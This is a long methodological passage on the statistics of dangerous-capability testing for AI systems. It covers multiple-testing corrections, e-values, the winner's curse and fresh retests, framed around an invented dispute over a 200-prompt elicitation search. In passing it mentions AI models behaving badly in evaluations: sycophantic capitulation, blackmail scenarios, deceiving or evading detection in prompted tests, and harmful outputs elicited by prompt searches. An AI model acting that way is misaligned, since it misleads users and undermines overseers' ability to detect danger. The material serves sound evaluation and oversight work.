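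A single campaign provides little evidence about how often such campaigns succeed. If the only campaign finds a working prompt, the exact 95% interval for the chance that another would do the same is 2.5% to 100%. Five successes in five independent campaigns would raise the lower limit to 48%. Additional independent campaigns are expensive, but they test whether other people with similar skills would also find a working prompt, which thousands of extra runs by the same team cannot do. Once a campaign has found a prompt, testers can measure that prompt's success rate with repeated runs.

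The strength of the evidence from a successful campaign also depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against safe systems. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. One success would multiply the odds that a system is dangerous by nine. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, one success would multiply those odds by only 1.06.

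If the team in the invented dispute wrote its 200 prompts adaptively, no standard error formula applies to the 5% average, because that average would depend largely on how early the team found wording that worked and how many variations of it they tried afterwards.

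## Correcting the result for the number of tests

Suppose the testers in the dispute wrote all 200 prompts before running any of them, so that each prompt is a separate test. The best prompt's one-sided p-value of 0.043 does not account for the other 199 prompts, but several standard corrections do.

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the accepted risk of a false positive equally among the tests. With a total risk of 5% and 200 prompts, a prompt passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 200 × 0.00025, or 5%. This limit holds whether or not the tests are independent.

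| Successes in 20 runs | P-value against a 10% limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.0024 |
| 8 | 0.00042 |
| 9 | 0.00006 |

A prompt therefore needs 9 successes to pass, and the testers' best prompt has 5. The same correction works for error bars. Correcting for 200 prompts lowers the one-sided lower limit for the best prompt's success rate from 10.4% to about 3%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a similar method, the Šidák correction, for sets of intervals that should all be right at once when samples are smaller than 100. The Šidák correction is exact for independent tests, but with 200 prompts it only moves the cut-off from 0.00025 to 0.000256.

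Bonferroni is stricter here than it has to be, because successes come in whole numbers. If every prompt's true rate were exactly 10%, the chance that at least one of the 200 would reach 9 successes would be only about 1.2%. Lowering the requirement to 8 would raise that chance to 8%, which is too high.

The correction also makes real crossings easy to miss. A prompt with a true success rate of 25% would reach 9 successes in 20 runs only about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would do so about 75% of the time. A result that is not significant after the correction is not evidence that the system is safe. Testers can reduce the problem by running each prompt more times, or avoid most of it by retesting the best prompt on fresh runs.

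### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Two other procedures let more results through. To compare them with Bonferroni, take a smaller search of five prompts, each with 20 runs.

| Prompt | Successes | P-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 7 | 0.0024 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| C | 6 | 0.0113 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
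| D | 5 | 0.0432 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| E | 5 | 0.0432 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni passes A and B, Holm also passes C, and Benjamini–Hochberg passes all five.

The procedure in Holm (1979), *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If that passes, it compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests that have not yet passed, continuing until one fails. Here A, B and C pass, D fails against 0.025, and the procedure stops before E.

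Holm's procedure controls the same error rate as Bonferroni. Suppose *N* of the prompts are really at or below the limit. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at least a 95% chance that none of those *N* has a p-value of 0.05/*N* or lower. Until the procedure makes its first mistake, it has passed only prompts that are above the limit, so at least *N* tests remain and the cut-off is no higher than 0.05/*N*. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that it makes no mistakes.

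Holm argued that his procedure should replace Bonferroni wherever people use it, because it passes everything that Bonferroni passes and sometimes more. In one of his examples, four of ten tests had no real effect, four had very large effects and two had moderate ones. His procedure found both moderate effects 56.5% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Bonferroni. It has this advantage only when there are other strong results to remove first. The best prompt in a search doesn't benefit, because Holm's first step tests the strongest result against the same threshold as Bonferroni.

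The third procedure instead controls the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, defined this as the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, counting it as zero when nothing passes. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give the one in position *i* a cut-off of 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. They then find the largest p-value that is at or below its cut-off. That result passes, and so does every result with a smaller p-value. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent.

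Whether one prompt passes can depend on a single run of another. In the list above, E passes immediately because its p-value of 0.0432 is below 0.05. D then passes too, although its p-value is above its own cut-off of 0.04. If E had had one fewer success, its p-value would have been 0.13, and both E and D would have failed.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with a trial of two heart attack treatments in 421 patients. The trial's report claimed that one treatment substantially lowered deaths in hospital, based on a p-value of 0.0095, but this was one of 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. Only three comparisons had p-values below Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0033. The comparison of deaths had the fourth smallest p-value, so it missed that cut-off, but it was below the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off for its rank, 0.0133.

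The testers' result in the original dispute is not significant under any of the three procedures. A prompt with 5 successes would pass Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least 173 of the 200 prompts had 5 or more successes. The search produced only 200 successes, enough for at most 40 such prompts.

### Whether false-discovery control suits an accusation

Benjamini and Hochberg intended their method partly for screening, such as testing many chemicals to find candidates for new drugs. A few false leads are acceptable in screening because a second round of tests will weed them out. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, used the method to screen for kinds of prompt edit that go with better or worse scores. Before correction, 11 of their 60 tests were significant, compared with about three expected by chance alone. Two were still significant after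 correction. They treated the other nine only as ideas for further work.

A false positive matters more in an accusation. Benjamini and Hochberg themselves wrote that family-wise control is important when one false positive would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is a study that compares several new treatments with a standard one and picks a single winner. Testers who try several prompts and report the best one are doing much the same.

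Benjamini–Hochberg is acceptable, however, if the testers claim only that at least one prompt exceeds the limit. That claim is false only when no prompt does, and in that case any statistically significant result is a false positive. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate, so Benjamini–Hochberg limits the risk of a false accusation to 5%, just as Bonferroni does.

It is much weaker support for a claim about a specific prompt. The 5% is an average over everything that passes, and the errors tend to be among the weakest results. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) reran the simulations from the 1995 paper and found cases in which the last result to pass was false more than 30% of the time, even though the false discovery rate stayed within 5%. They propose a stricter procedure that limits the chance that this last result is false. At the 5%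 level, it would pass only A, B and C in the list above, dropping both prompts with 5 successes.

The same problem arises when a regulator tests many systems. If it accuses 20 of them using a 5% false discovery rate, it should expect up to one of the accusations to be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which systems to examine more closely. But if the next step is a recall, the accuracy of the other 19 accusations doesn't help a developer who was wrongly accused.

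### Related prompts and resampling

Bonferroni allows for the worst case, in which false positives never happen together, so it is stricter than necessary when several prompts tend to produce false positives at the same time. Hemerik (2026) explains in the introductory text *Multiple Testing* that the actual family-wise error rate can then be far below 5%, under Holm as well as Bonferroni.

Prompts share luck when their runs share something that varies. If every run has its own seed and the runs share nothing else that varies, a lucky streak for one prompt has no effect on another, even if both describe the same scenario in similar words. But the testers might, for example, run every prompt on the same 20 simulated computer networks, some of which happen to be easy to attack. A set with many easy networks would raise the scores of all 200 prompts at once, and rewordings of one scenario would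 probably succeed on the same networks. In the extreme case, ten rewordings of each of 20 scenarios would always agree, leaving only 20 different tests. The cut-off would be 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and 7 successes would be enough instead of 9.

Testers rarely know how strongly their prompts are related, but they can estimate the effect from the data by resampling. Westfall and Young developed the best-known method, often called maxT, in 1993. *Multiple tests of association with biological annotation metadata* (2008) sets out a version based on the bootstrap, which would work as follows for the shared networks:

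1. Put the results in a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each network.
2. For each prompt, subtract 10% from the success rate and divide by the standard error. This is the prompt's test statistic.
3. Draw a new set of columns at random, with repeats allowed. Keep each column whole, so that every prompt gets the same networks.
4. Recalculate every prompt's statistic from the new columns, but subtract the prompt's original success rate instead of 10%. The new statistics then vary around zero, as they would if every prompt were exactly at the limit.
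5. Record the largest of the 200 new statistics.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times, and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. A prompt passes if its original statistic is above that value.

A prompt's corrected p-value is the share of the maxima that exceed its original statistic. If the statistics for related prompts rise and fall together, the largest of the 200 is usually smaller than it would be if the prompts were unrelated, so the cut-off is lower. Testers can then remove the prompts that passed and repeat the procedure on the rest, as in Holm's method.

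MaxT can detect many more effects than Holm's procedure. In a data set on riboflavin production, Hemerik reports that Holm's procedure found 53 effects and maxT found 74. In a small example, he tests whether fuel economy is related to ten other features of five car models, allowing a 10% risk of any false positive. He finds two relationships with maxT and none with Bonferroni or Holm.

The bootstrap version is only approximate in small samples, though, and 20 networks are too few when successes are rare. If a prompt never succeeded, its resampled results would show no variation. A version that shuffles labels instead of drawing columns can be exact, but it is better suited to comparisons, such as testing whether the system said to have crossed the threshold outperforms a weaker one on the same networks.

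Tests can also be related because they compare the same systems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, and compared them in all six pairs. At least one comparison was falsely significant in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26.5%. The rate was lower because the comparisons overlap. For example, model A's score affects its comparisons with B, C and D. The rate was still almost four times the intended 5%, and a Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4.2%. So testers can't skip the correction just because their tests are related. When the same paper compared six real models, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after.

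### Which tests to count

All of these corrections apply to a family, the set of tests whose results the testers judge together. The family could be just the 200 prompts, or it could include every scaffold, system and ability the team tested. The table shows the result a prompt with 20 runs would need under the Bonferroni correction if the testers had also run all 200 prompts in each of the other conditions.

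| What the family includes | Number of tests | Successes needed in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt chosen in advance | 1 | 5 |
| 200 prompts | 200 | 9 |
| The same prompts in 2 scaffolds | 400 | 9 |
| And on 5 systems | 2,000 | 10 |
| And for 10 abilities | 20,000 | 11 |
| And by 1,000 such teams | 20 million | 14 |

The requirement rises slowly with the number of tests. A prompt that succeeds in 15 of 20 runs passes with any of these families, so the choice of family changes the result only in weaker cases, which are usually the ones in dispute.

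A sensible rule is to count every test that could have led to the same announcement. The testers would have accused this system if any prompt had worked in any scaffold, so the correction should cover all the prompts and scaffolds. Whether to count tests of other systems and abilities is less clear. A developer can reasonably ask for a 5% limit on the chance of a false accusation against its own system, and that chance doesn't depend on how many other companies' systems the testers examined. But if the testers would have published a report about whichever of the five systems did worst, and want at least a 95% chance that it contains no false accusation, they need to count all five. Likewise, they need to count all ten abilities if they would have announced "a dangerous ability" whichever one they found.

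If 20 teams each test a harmless system with a 5% risk of error, they will produce one false alarm on average, and that is the result most likely to be published. Counting every tester in the world isn't practical, because nobody knows how many there are or what they tried. Replication by another team guards against these false alarms better than a stricter cut-off does.

The choice can change a verdict. In September 2026, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited a benchmark for sycophancy that measures how often a model gives up its answer when a user objects. They moved the instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question. One model then gave way 19.0 percentage points more often, and another 7.8 points less often. The p-value for the difference between the two models was 0.0059. They applied Holm's correction with three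 different families:

| Family | Cut-off for this result | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 main tests | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 13 tests from the experiment on the instruction's position | 0.00417 | No |
| All 41 tests | 0.00208 | No |

Gupta and colleagues print all three corrections but adopt the smallest family. They argue that the largest one counts a repeat of an earlier test as a new claim and gives routine checks the same weight as the main findings. That is a fair objection to counting all 41, since a team should not be penalised for replicating its own work, but a weaker one to the family of 13, which comes from the experiment behind the disputed result. The effect is best regarded as plausible but unconfirmed on this test alone.

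In other studies, how the tests are grouped hardly matters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that attaching a blank image to a harmless but sensitive request made several models refuse it much more often. They divided 69 tests into nine families, one for each claim, and used Holm for most families and Benjamini–Hochberg for two broad searches. They state that they defined the families after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the corrections changed only two of the 69 results, and the main finding also passed a Bonferroni correction for all 69 tests. Testers who are unsure which family to use can check whether their main result passes the strictest reasonable correction.

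Choosing the family of tests beforehand is better still. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), a study of when one language model can catch another's errors, declared its three main families before training or scoring the models involved. It ran about a dozen families in total, reported the failures too, and claimed no significance for results outside those families.

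### Stopping at the first significant result

The number of tests also depends on how often the testers check the results. Suppose they run one prompt and check the p-value after every run, planning to stop as soon as it drops below 0.05. If the prompt's true success rate is exactly 10%, a single check after 20 runs would give a false positive 4.3% of the time. Checking after each of the 20 runs raises this to 9.1%. Two successes in the first three runs already give a p-value of 0.028, and a tester who stops there never sees the failures that would probably have followed. If the testers can keep running the prompt indefinitely, the p-value is certain to fall below 0.05 eventually, even though the true success rate does not exceed the 10% limit.

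Testers often have good reason to stop early because long runs are expensive. Sequential tests allow this by using a standard of evidence that remains valid however often the testers check the results. The classic example is the sequential probability ratio test, published by Abraham Wald in 1945, which compares two possible success rates chosen beforehand, such as 10% and 25%. After each run, the testers update the ratio of how likely the results so far would be at 25% to how likely they would be at 10%. A success is 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 2.5. A failure has a 75% chance at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower, so it multiplies the ratio by 75/90, or about 0.83. If the testers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, they stop and conclude in favour of 25% when the ratio reaches about 19, or in favour of 10% when it falls to about 1/19.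 Seventeen failures in a row from the start would be enough to conclude in favour of 10%.

Wald's test needs few runs. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on checking whether a change to an AI agent makes it more harmful, derives lower limits on the number of live trials a test needs, and notes that Wald's test approaches these limits as the permitted error rates fall.

The same ratio is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. At a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier per run is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83, which comes to 1. The e-value behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with one dollar can't expect to make a profit, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The testers can therefore check the e-value after every run, stop at any time, and reject the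 null hypothesis if it reaches 20.

For the best prompt in the dispute, the e-value after 20 runs is 2.5⁵ × 0.83¹⁵, or about 6.3, which is too low even before any correction for the search. A prompt needs 7 successes in 20 runs to have an e-value above 20, compared with 5 in the ordinary test, because the e-value method allows testers to stop at any time. But if a prompt succeeds in four of its first five runs, its e-value reaches 33 and the testers can stop there.

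E-values are also easy to combine, because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, however the tests are related. The testers can therefore test whether any prompt exceeds the limit by averaging all 200 e-values and checking whether the result reaches 20. In the dispute, the average can't be higher than about 1.3, even if the 200 successes were concentrated in 40 prompts with 5 each. To claim that a particular prompt exceeds the limit, using the equivalent of Bonferroni, the testers would need an e-value of 20 × 200, or 4,000, for that prompt, which takes 11 successes in 20 runs.

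E-values also work for an adaptive search, where the usual standard errors fail. The testers keep one running total for the whole search and decide before each run whether to bet on it. As long as no prompt exceeds 10%, each bet is at best fair, even if the testers chose the prompt because of earlier results. They could bet nothing while exploring and then bet only on new runs of the most promising prompt, which amounts to a fresh retest. They must not bet on runs whose results they have already seen.

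### Showing that abilities are absent

To show that a system is below the limit, a developer has to reverse the test and make the null hypothesis a success rate at or above 10%. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) gives exact tests of this kind for any limit and number of independent trials. With no successes, a developer would need 29 runs, because a system with a true rate of 10% has about a 4.7% chance of failing 29 times in a row.

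Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several abilities at once. The Simes test uses the same cut-offs as Benjamini–Hochberg to decide whether at least one null hypothesis in a set is false. Under Bonferroni, a developer who tests ten abilities needs a p-value of at most 0.005 for each one it declares absent, which takes 51 runs without a success.

The developer needs no correction to claim that all ten abilities are below the limit, provided that all ten tests must pass. If even one ability is really at or above the limit, the developer can wrongly make the claim only if the test of that ability fails to detect it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Requiring ten passes therefore makes a false all-clear less likely, unlike searching through 200 prompts for one success, which raises the chance of wrongly concluding that the system crossed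 a threshold.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's version of Wald's test gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent abilities had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

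## Retesting the best prompt on fresh runs

Correcting for the number of tests can show that 5 successes in 20 runs is weak evidence, but it cannot make the evidence stronger. The testers can get stronger evidence by running the chosen prompt again and counting only the new runs.

### Why the best score is too high

A prompt's observed success rate depends partly on its true rate and partly on luck. When testers pick the prompt with the highest observed rate out of many, they tend to pick one that had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

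In the invented dispute, suppose that all 200 prompts have a true rate of 5%. The binomial distribution gives the chance that one prompt has exactly *k* successes in 20 runs:

C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20 − *k*)

The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 35.8%, 37.7%, 18.9% and 6.0%. These add up to 98.4%, so one prompt has a 1.6% chance of at least 4 successes. The chance that all 200 prompts stay below 4 is 0.984 to the 200th power, or about 4%, so the best prompt has at least 4 successes in about 96% of searches. One prompt has a 1.33% chance of exactly 4 successes and a 0.26% chance of 5 or more.

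| Successes in 20 runs | Chance for one prompt | Chance for the best of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.5% | more than 99.99% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 96% |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 40% |
| 6 or more | 0.03% | 6% |

On average, the best prompt has 4.4 successes, an observed rate of 22%. The testers would therefore overstate its true rate by about 17 percentage points even if they counted correctly.

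The error shrinks as each score is based on more data. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 public rankings of AI models were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, was only 0.9 points, but 7 of the 13 new records set on that test in 2025 were improvements of less than that.

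Prompt searches often use far fewer tasks. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best. When the search used 16 test items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 items kept out of the search. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a published program for improving prompts. With 16 items, the reported gain on banking questions was 18.8 points, but the real gain was about 1.2.

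A larger search is also more likely to include a prompt that works, so a high best score is not always luck. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each of many queries would produce a given harmful behaviour. The highest chance in a set rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could use sets of 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The best of 200 prompts may therefore be strong, lucky or both, and its first 20 runs aren't enough to tell which.

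### The procedure

1. **Freeze the set-up.** The testers save the exact prompt, scaffold, tools, settings and model version, along with the judge's instructions and cut-off.
2. **Fix the test.** They write down the number of new runs, the statistical test, the result that would count as a crossing, and what they will do about runs that crash. They give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
3. **Run it once.** Every run starts afresh with a new seed, and nobody changes the prompt or stops early after seeing results.
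4. **Check the outputs.** Experts read the hits and a sample of the other outputs, as they did after the search.
5. **Analyse only the new runs.** The testers report the original 5 in 20 as the reason for choosing the prompt, and leave it out of the new estimate.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations in advance, adds that the final report should explain any departure from the plan.

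The retest needs no correction for the 200 prompts, because only one prompt is tested and its earlier luck does not affect the new runs. If the testers use the new results to improve the wording, those runs become part of the search, and the improved prompt needs its own retest.

### Two ways the dispute could end

Suppose the testers fix the retest at 200 runs. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, they need at least 28 successes to show that the prompt's success rate is above the 10% limit. To show that the rate is below the limit, they need 12 or fewer successes with a one-sided test in the other direction.

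| Successes in 200 fresh runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Conclusion about the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% | Below the limit |
| 40 | 20% | 14.7% to 26.2% | Above the limit |

With 10 successes, the testers have to withdraw their claim. A prompt with a true rate of 10% would do this badly only about 0.8% of the time. Picking the best of 200 weak prompts should lead to a drop on retesting, so the fall from 25% to 5% would not show that anyone cheated or that the model had changed. The developer still could not announce that the system is safe, because the rule applies to any prompt an ordinary user could find and the retest covers only one.

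With 40 successes, the system has crossed the threshold if the experts confirm those successes and the prompt is within an ordinary user's reach. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 40 or more successes would be about 0.00002. The developer's average of 5% does not rebut this result. The testers should now report the rate as 20% instead of 25%.

The original search favoured one explanation over the other by a factor of less than two. Either of these results would favour one true rate, 5% or 25%, over the other by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

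A result from 13 to 27 would be inconclusive, so the plan should state in advance whether the system would then stay on the market and whether the testers may run a second, larger test.

### Choosing the number of runs

Another 20 runs would be too few. A prompt with a true success rate of 25% would reach 5 successes only 59% of the time, so the retest would often miss a serious crossing. The chance of detecting a real crossing is called the test's power, and 80% is a common minimum.

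To calculate the number of runs, the testers have to assume a true rate. The 25% from the search is a poor choice because it is probably inflated. They should instead use the smallest crossing that they would not want to miss. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, give an approximate formula. For a true rate *p*, a limit *L*, 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, it is

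*n* = [(0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.64 × √(*L*(1 − *L*))) / (*p* − *L*)]²

They also describe an exact method, which tries one sample size after another until the binomial distribution gives enough power.

| True rate | Runs by the formula | Runs by the exact method | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 40 | 8 |
| 20% | 69 | 78 | 13 |
| 15% | 253 | 270 | 36 |

A true rate of 12% would take about 1,500 runs. Halving the distance between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

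Krishnamoorthy and Peng point out that more runs do not always give more power, because the required number of successes goes up in whole steps. With 262 runs, the testers need 35 successes, and if the true rate is 15%, they have nearly an 80% chance of getting them. With 263 runs, they need 36, and the chance falls to 75%.

With the 200 runs in the example, the test has 99% power if the true rate is 20% but only 68% if it is 15%. If the prompt's true rate is 5%, the developer has about an 80% chance of showing that it is below the limit. If the testers consider 15% a serious crossing, they should plan for 270 runs.

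Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. They calculate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

### What the new runs test

Fresh seeds test whether this prompt, in this set-up, succeeds as often as the search suggested. But if the judge mistakes a certain style of harmless answer for a success, it will make the same mistake in the retest. A fault in the test environment or a memorised answer will also carry over, so a high success rate on fresh seeds can be very precise and still not reflect what the test was meant to measure.

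To test the ability behind the successes, the testers need new task items. If they found the prompt by having the system attack 20 simulated networks, they should try it on networks not used in the search. A prompt that works only on the old networks may contain a hint that happens to fit them. Results on the same new network will tend to agree, so adding networks is better than rerunning a few. With 40 new networks, five runs on each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same network, the design effect is 2.2, so the 200 runs are equivalent to only about 91 independent runs.

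Testers have to set aside the items for the final score before they start. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The percentages are a starting point, and the number of items in each set matters more.

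Running the prompt on other systems tests whether the finding applies beyond the original one. If the testers tuned the prompt on system A and then run it unchanged on B and C, the results for B and C are free of selection bias. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they tested other companies' models on blackmail scenarios developed on Anthropic's own. But a low rate on B does not prove that B is safer than A, because a different prompt might work well on B. A fair ranking would require a search of the same size and a retest for each system.

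Retesting the best prompt does not show whether someone else would find one equally good. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the performance of the prompt that won one search from the performance to expect if the whole search were run again. A retest cannot estimate the second, however many runs it has, because the prompt came from a single search. If a rule concerns what users can achieve with a prompt already in circulation, that prompt's rate is enough.

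### Retest or correct the original data

A retest usually takes far fewer runs than a correction needs to reach the same power. To give a prompt with a true rate of 25% an 80% chance of passing under a Bonferroni correction, the testers would need roughly 105 runs of every prompt, or 21,000 in all. Retesting only that prompt adds 40 runs to the 4,000 they have already made.

This comparison makes the retest look better than it is, because the search may pick the wrong prompt. If one prompt has a true rate of 25% and the other 199 have 5%, the strong one scores highest only about 57% of the time (with ties broken at random). The testers can reduce this risk by retesting the ten highest-scoring prompts, which would include the strong one about 85% of the time. They then have to correct for ten tests, which takes about 70 runs of each prompt, or 700 in all.

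Some newer methods try to correct the winner's score without new data. One of them measures how surprising the best result is, given that it was the best. According to *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), this amounts to comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 times the next smallest, which is usually about as strict as Bonferroni. In the dispute, a single other prompt with 2 successes in 20 would lower the cut-off to 0.030, so the best prompt's p-value of 0.043 would fail. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the method's confidence intervals can also become infinitely long when the top candidates are close together. A hybrid version avoids this by combining the method with a conservative interval that covers all the candidates at once.

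Geneticists have a stronger objection to relying on fresh data alone. When searching for genes linked to a disease, they often test many genetic markers on some volunteers and follow up the best ones on the rest. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) found that combining both stages almost always has more statistical power than analyzing the second stage alone, even though the combined data must meet a stricter standard. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that the combined analysis also uses the strength of each first-stage result. The correction must still cover all the original tests, as in *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits*, which followed up only some of its 3,205 genes but corrected for every one.

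That advice does not suit the invented dispute. The 2006 paper recommends combining the stages especially when the first stage includes at least 30% of the samples and at least 1% of the markers go on to the second. Here only 20 of the best prompt's 220 runs (9%) came from the search, and only one prompt in 200 (0.5%) was retested. To pass on the combined data with a Bonferroni correction, the prompt would need 35 successes in the fresh runs instead of 28. If its true success rate were 15%, its chance of passing would fall from 68% to about 19%. Combining the data makes more sense when runs are expensive and the testers follow up many prompts.

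A retest is also far easier to explain than a statistical correction. A minister or a judge can understand that the testers tried 200 prompts, picked the best, and ran it another 200 times, and that it worked 40 times. To understand a correction, they would need to learn some statistics to see why a p-value of 0.043 is not good enough when the usual cut-off is 0.05. Testers still need corrections when they cannot make new runs, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or because each run needs weeks of laboratory work.

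### How a retest can fail

The developer or the company hosting the model may have changed it since the search. Many providers offer a fixed version, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that users have no guarantee it stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 online access points to models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes across 29 of the access points. Some changes only involve hardware or software. But a developer who hears about a dangerous prompt may block it, and the retest would then give a low success rate for a prompt that really worked.

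Chauvin and colleagues test for such changes by repeatedly sending the model a single letter and recording the probabilities it assigns to the first word or fragment of its reply. If the average probabilities differ between two dates by more than chance would explain, something has changed. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the access points they could reach on one large platform reported these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes an alternative that needs only the model's ordinary output. The testers can also rerun a few prompts that they did not select for their scores. If those prompts now do much worse as well, the model has probably changed. The best protection is for the developer to keep a copy of the original version and give the testers access to it.

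Testers can also invalidate the retest by repeating it until it passes. A prompt with a true rate of exactly 10% has a 4.3% chance of reaching 28 successes in 200 runs. After five separate retests, the chance that at least one has passed is 20%, and after ten it is 36%. A developer who wants a low result can likewise repeat the retest until it fails. The dated plan makes this harder, but only if the outside party also learns of every retest the team starts. Testers who expect to need more than one round can use e-values, which allow for repeated checks.

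Finally, the held-out tasks may have leaked. If they appeared in the model's training data, a success may come from memory. A developer could also train the model to refuse those tasks, which would lower the score without removing the ability. Even without a leak to the developer, the testers spoil the tasks if they look at the results while still adjusting the prompt. As a remedy, an outside body can keep the tasks secret and run the test itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the American standards agency has started a programme of this kind, at first for models that work with both images and text. Every test still exposes the tasks to the company that runs the model, so testers need a supply of new ones.

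## Deciding whether a search was fair elicitation or fishing

Suppose the retest in the invented dispute gives 40 successes in 200 runs, so luck can no longer explain the result. The developer can still object that no ordinary user would have searched as hard as the testers did, and the testers can reply that some users would search harder. Whether the search was fair depends on whom the rule was meant to stop and on how much of the result came from the system rather than the testers, so statistics alone cannot settle the dispute.

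### The case for searching

People who want to misuse a system rarely give up after one refusal, and together they can try far more prompts than a test team. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 works. A team that tries 200 has about a 2% chance of finding one. If 1,000 users try 200 prompts each, at least one user will almost certainly find one and can post it online. The Frontier Model Forum says that elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a release, so people may be able to elicit an ability months later that nobody could elicit at launch. It suggests that developers leave a margin for this or treat their results as valid for a limited time.

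This argument is convincing for a system that anyone can use. It is weaker if the developer suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, or if users cannot tell a working answer from a useless one.

Many thresholds also concern what people could get a system to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds as "things an AI system might be able to help someone do" or might do alone. A refusal in ordinary use is poor evidence about a threshold of that kind. But some thresholds require more than one success. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document, the lowest of three tiers for loss of control includes models that deceive "in narrow, highly prompted scenarios". The middle tier requires a model that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. A long search that ends in one deceptive transcript could support the lowest tier but not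 the middle one. (OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.)

Weak testing can miss real abilities and produce scores that are far too low. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaws rose from 5% to 100% with a better scaffold and more attempts. Such cases don't show how often weak testing hides a dangerous ability, because a model can exploit every software flaw in a benchmark and still be far from a danger threshold.

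### The case against

Testers who try hard enough can often get an alarming short output from almost any system, as critics of prompt searches say. But the criticism is wrong for many long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every time on AISI's hardest simulated network. Testers can check whether the criticism applies to their own task by running the same search on systems that they and the critics both accept as safe enough.

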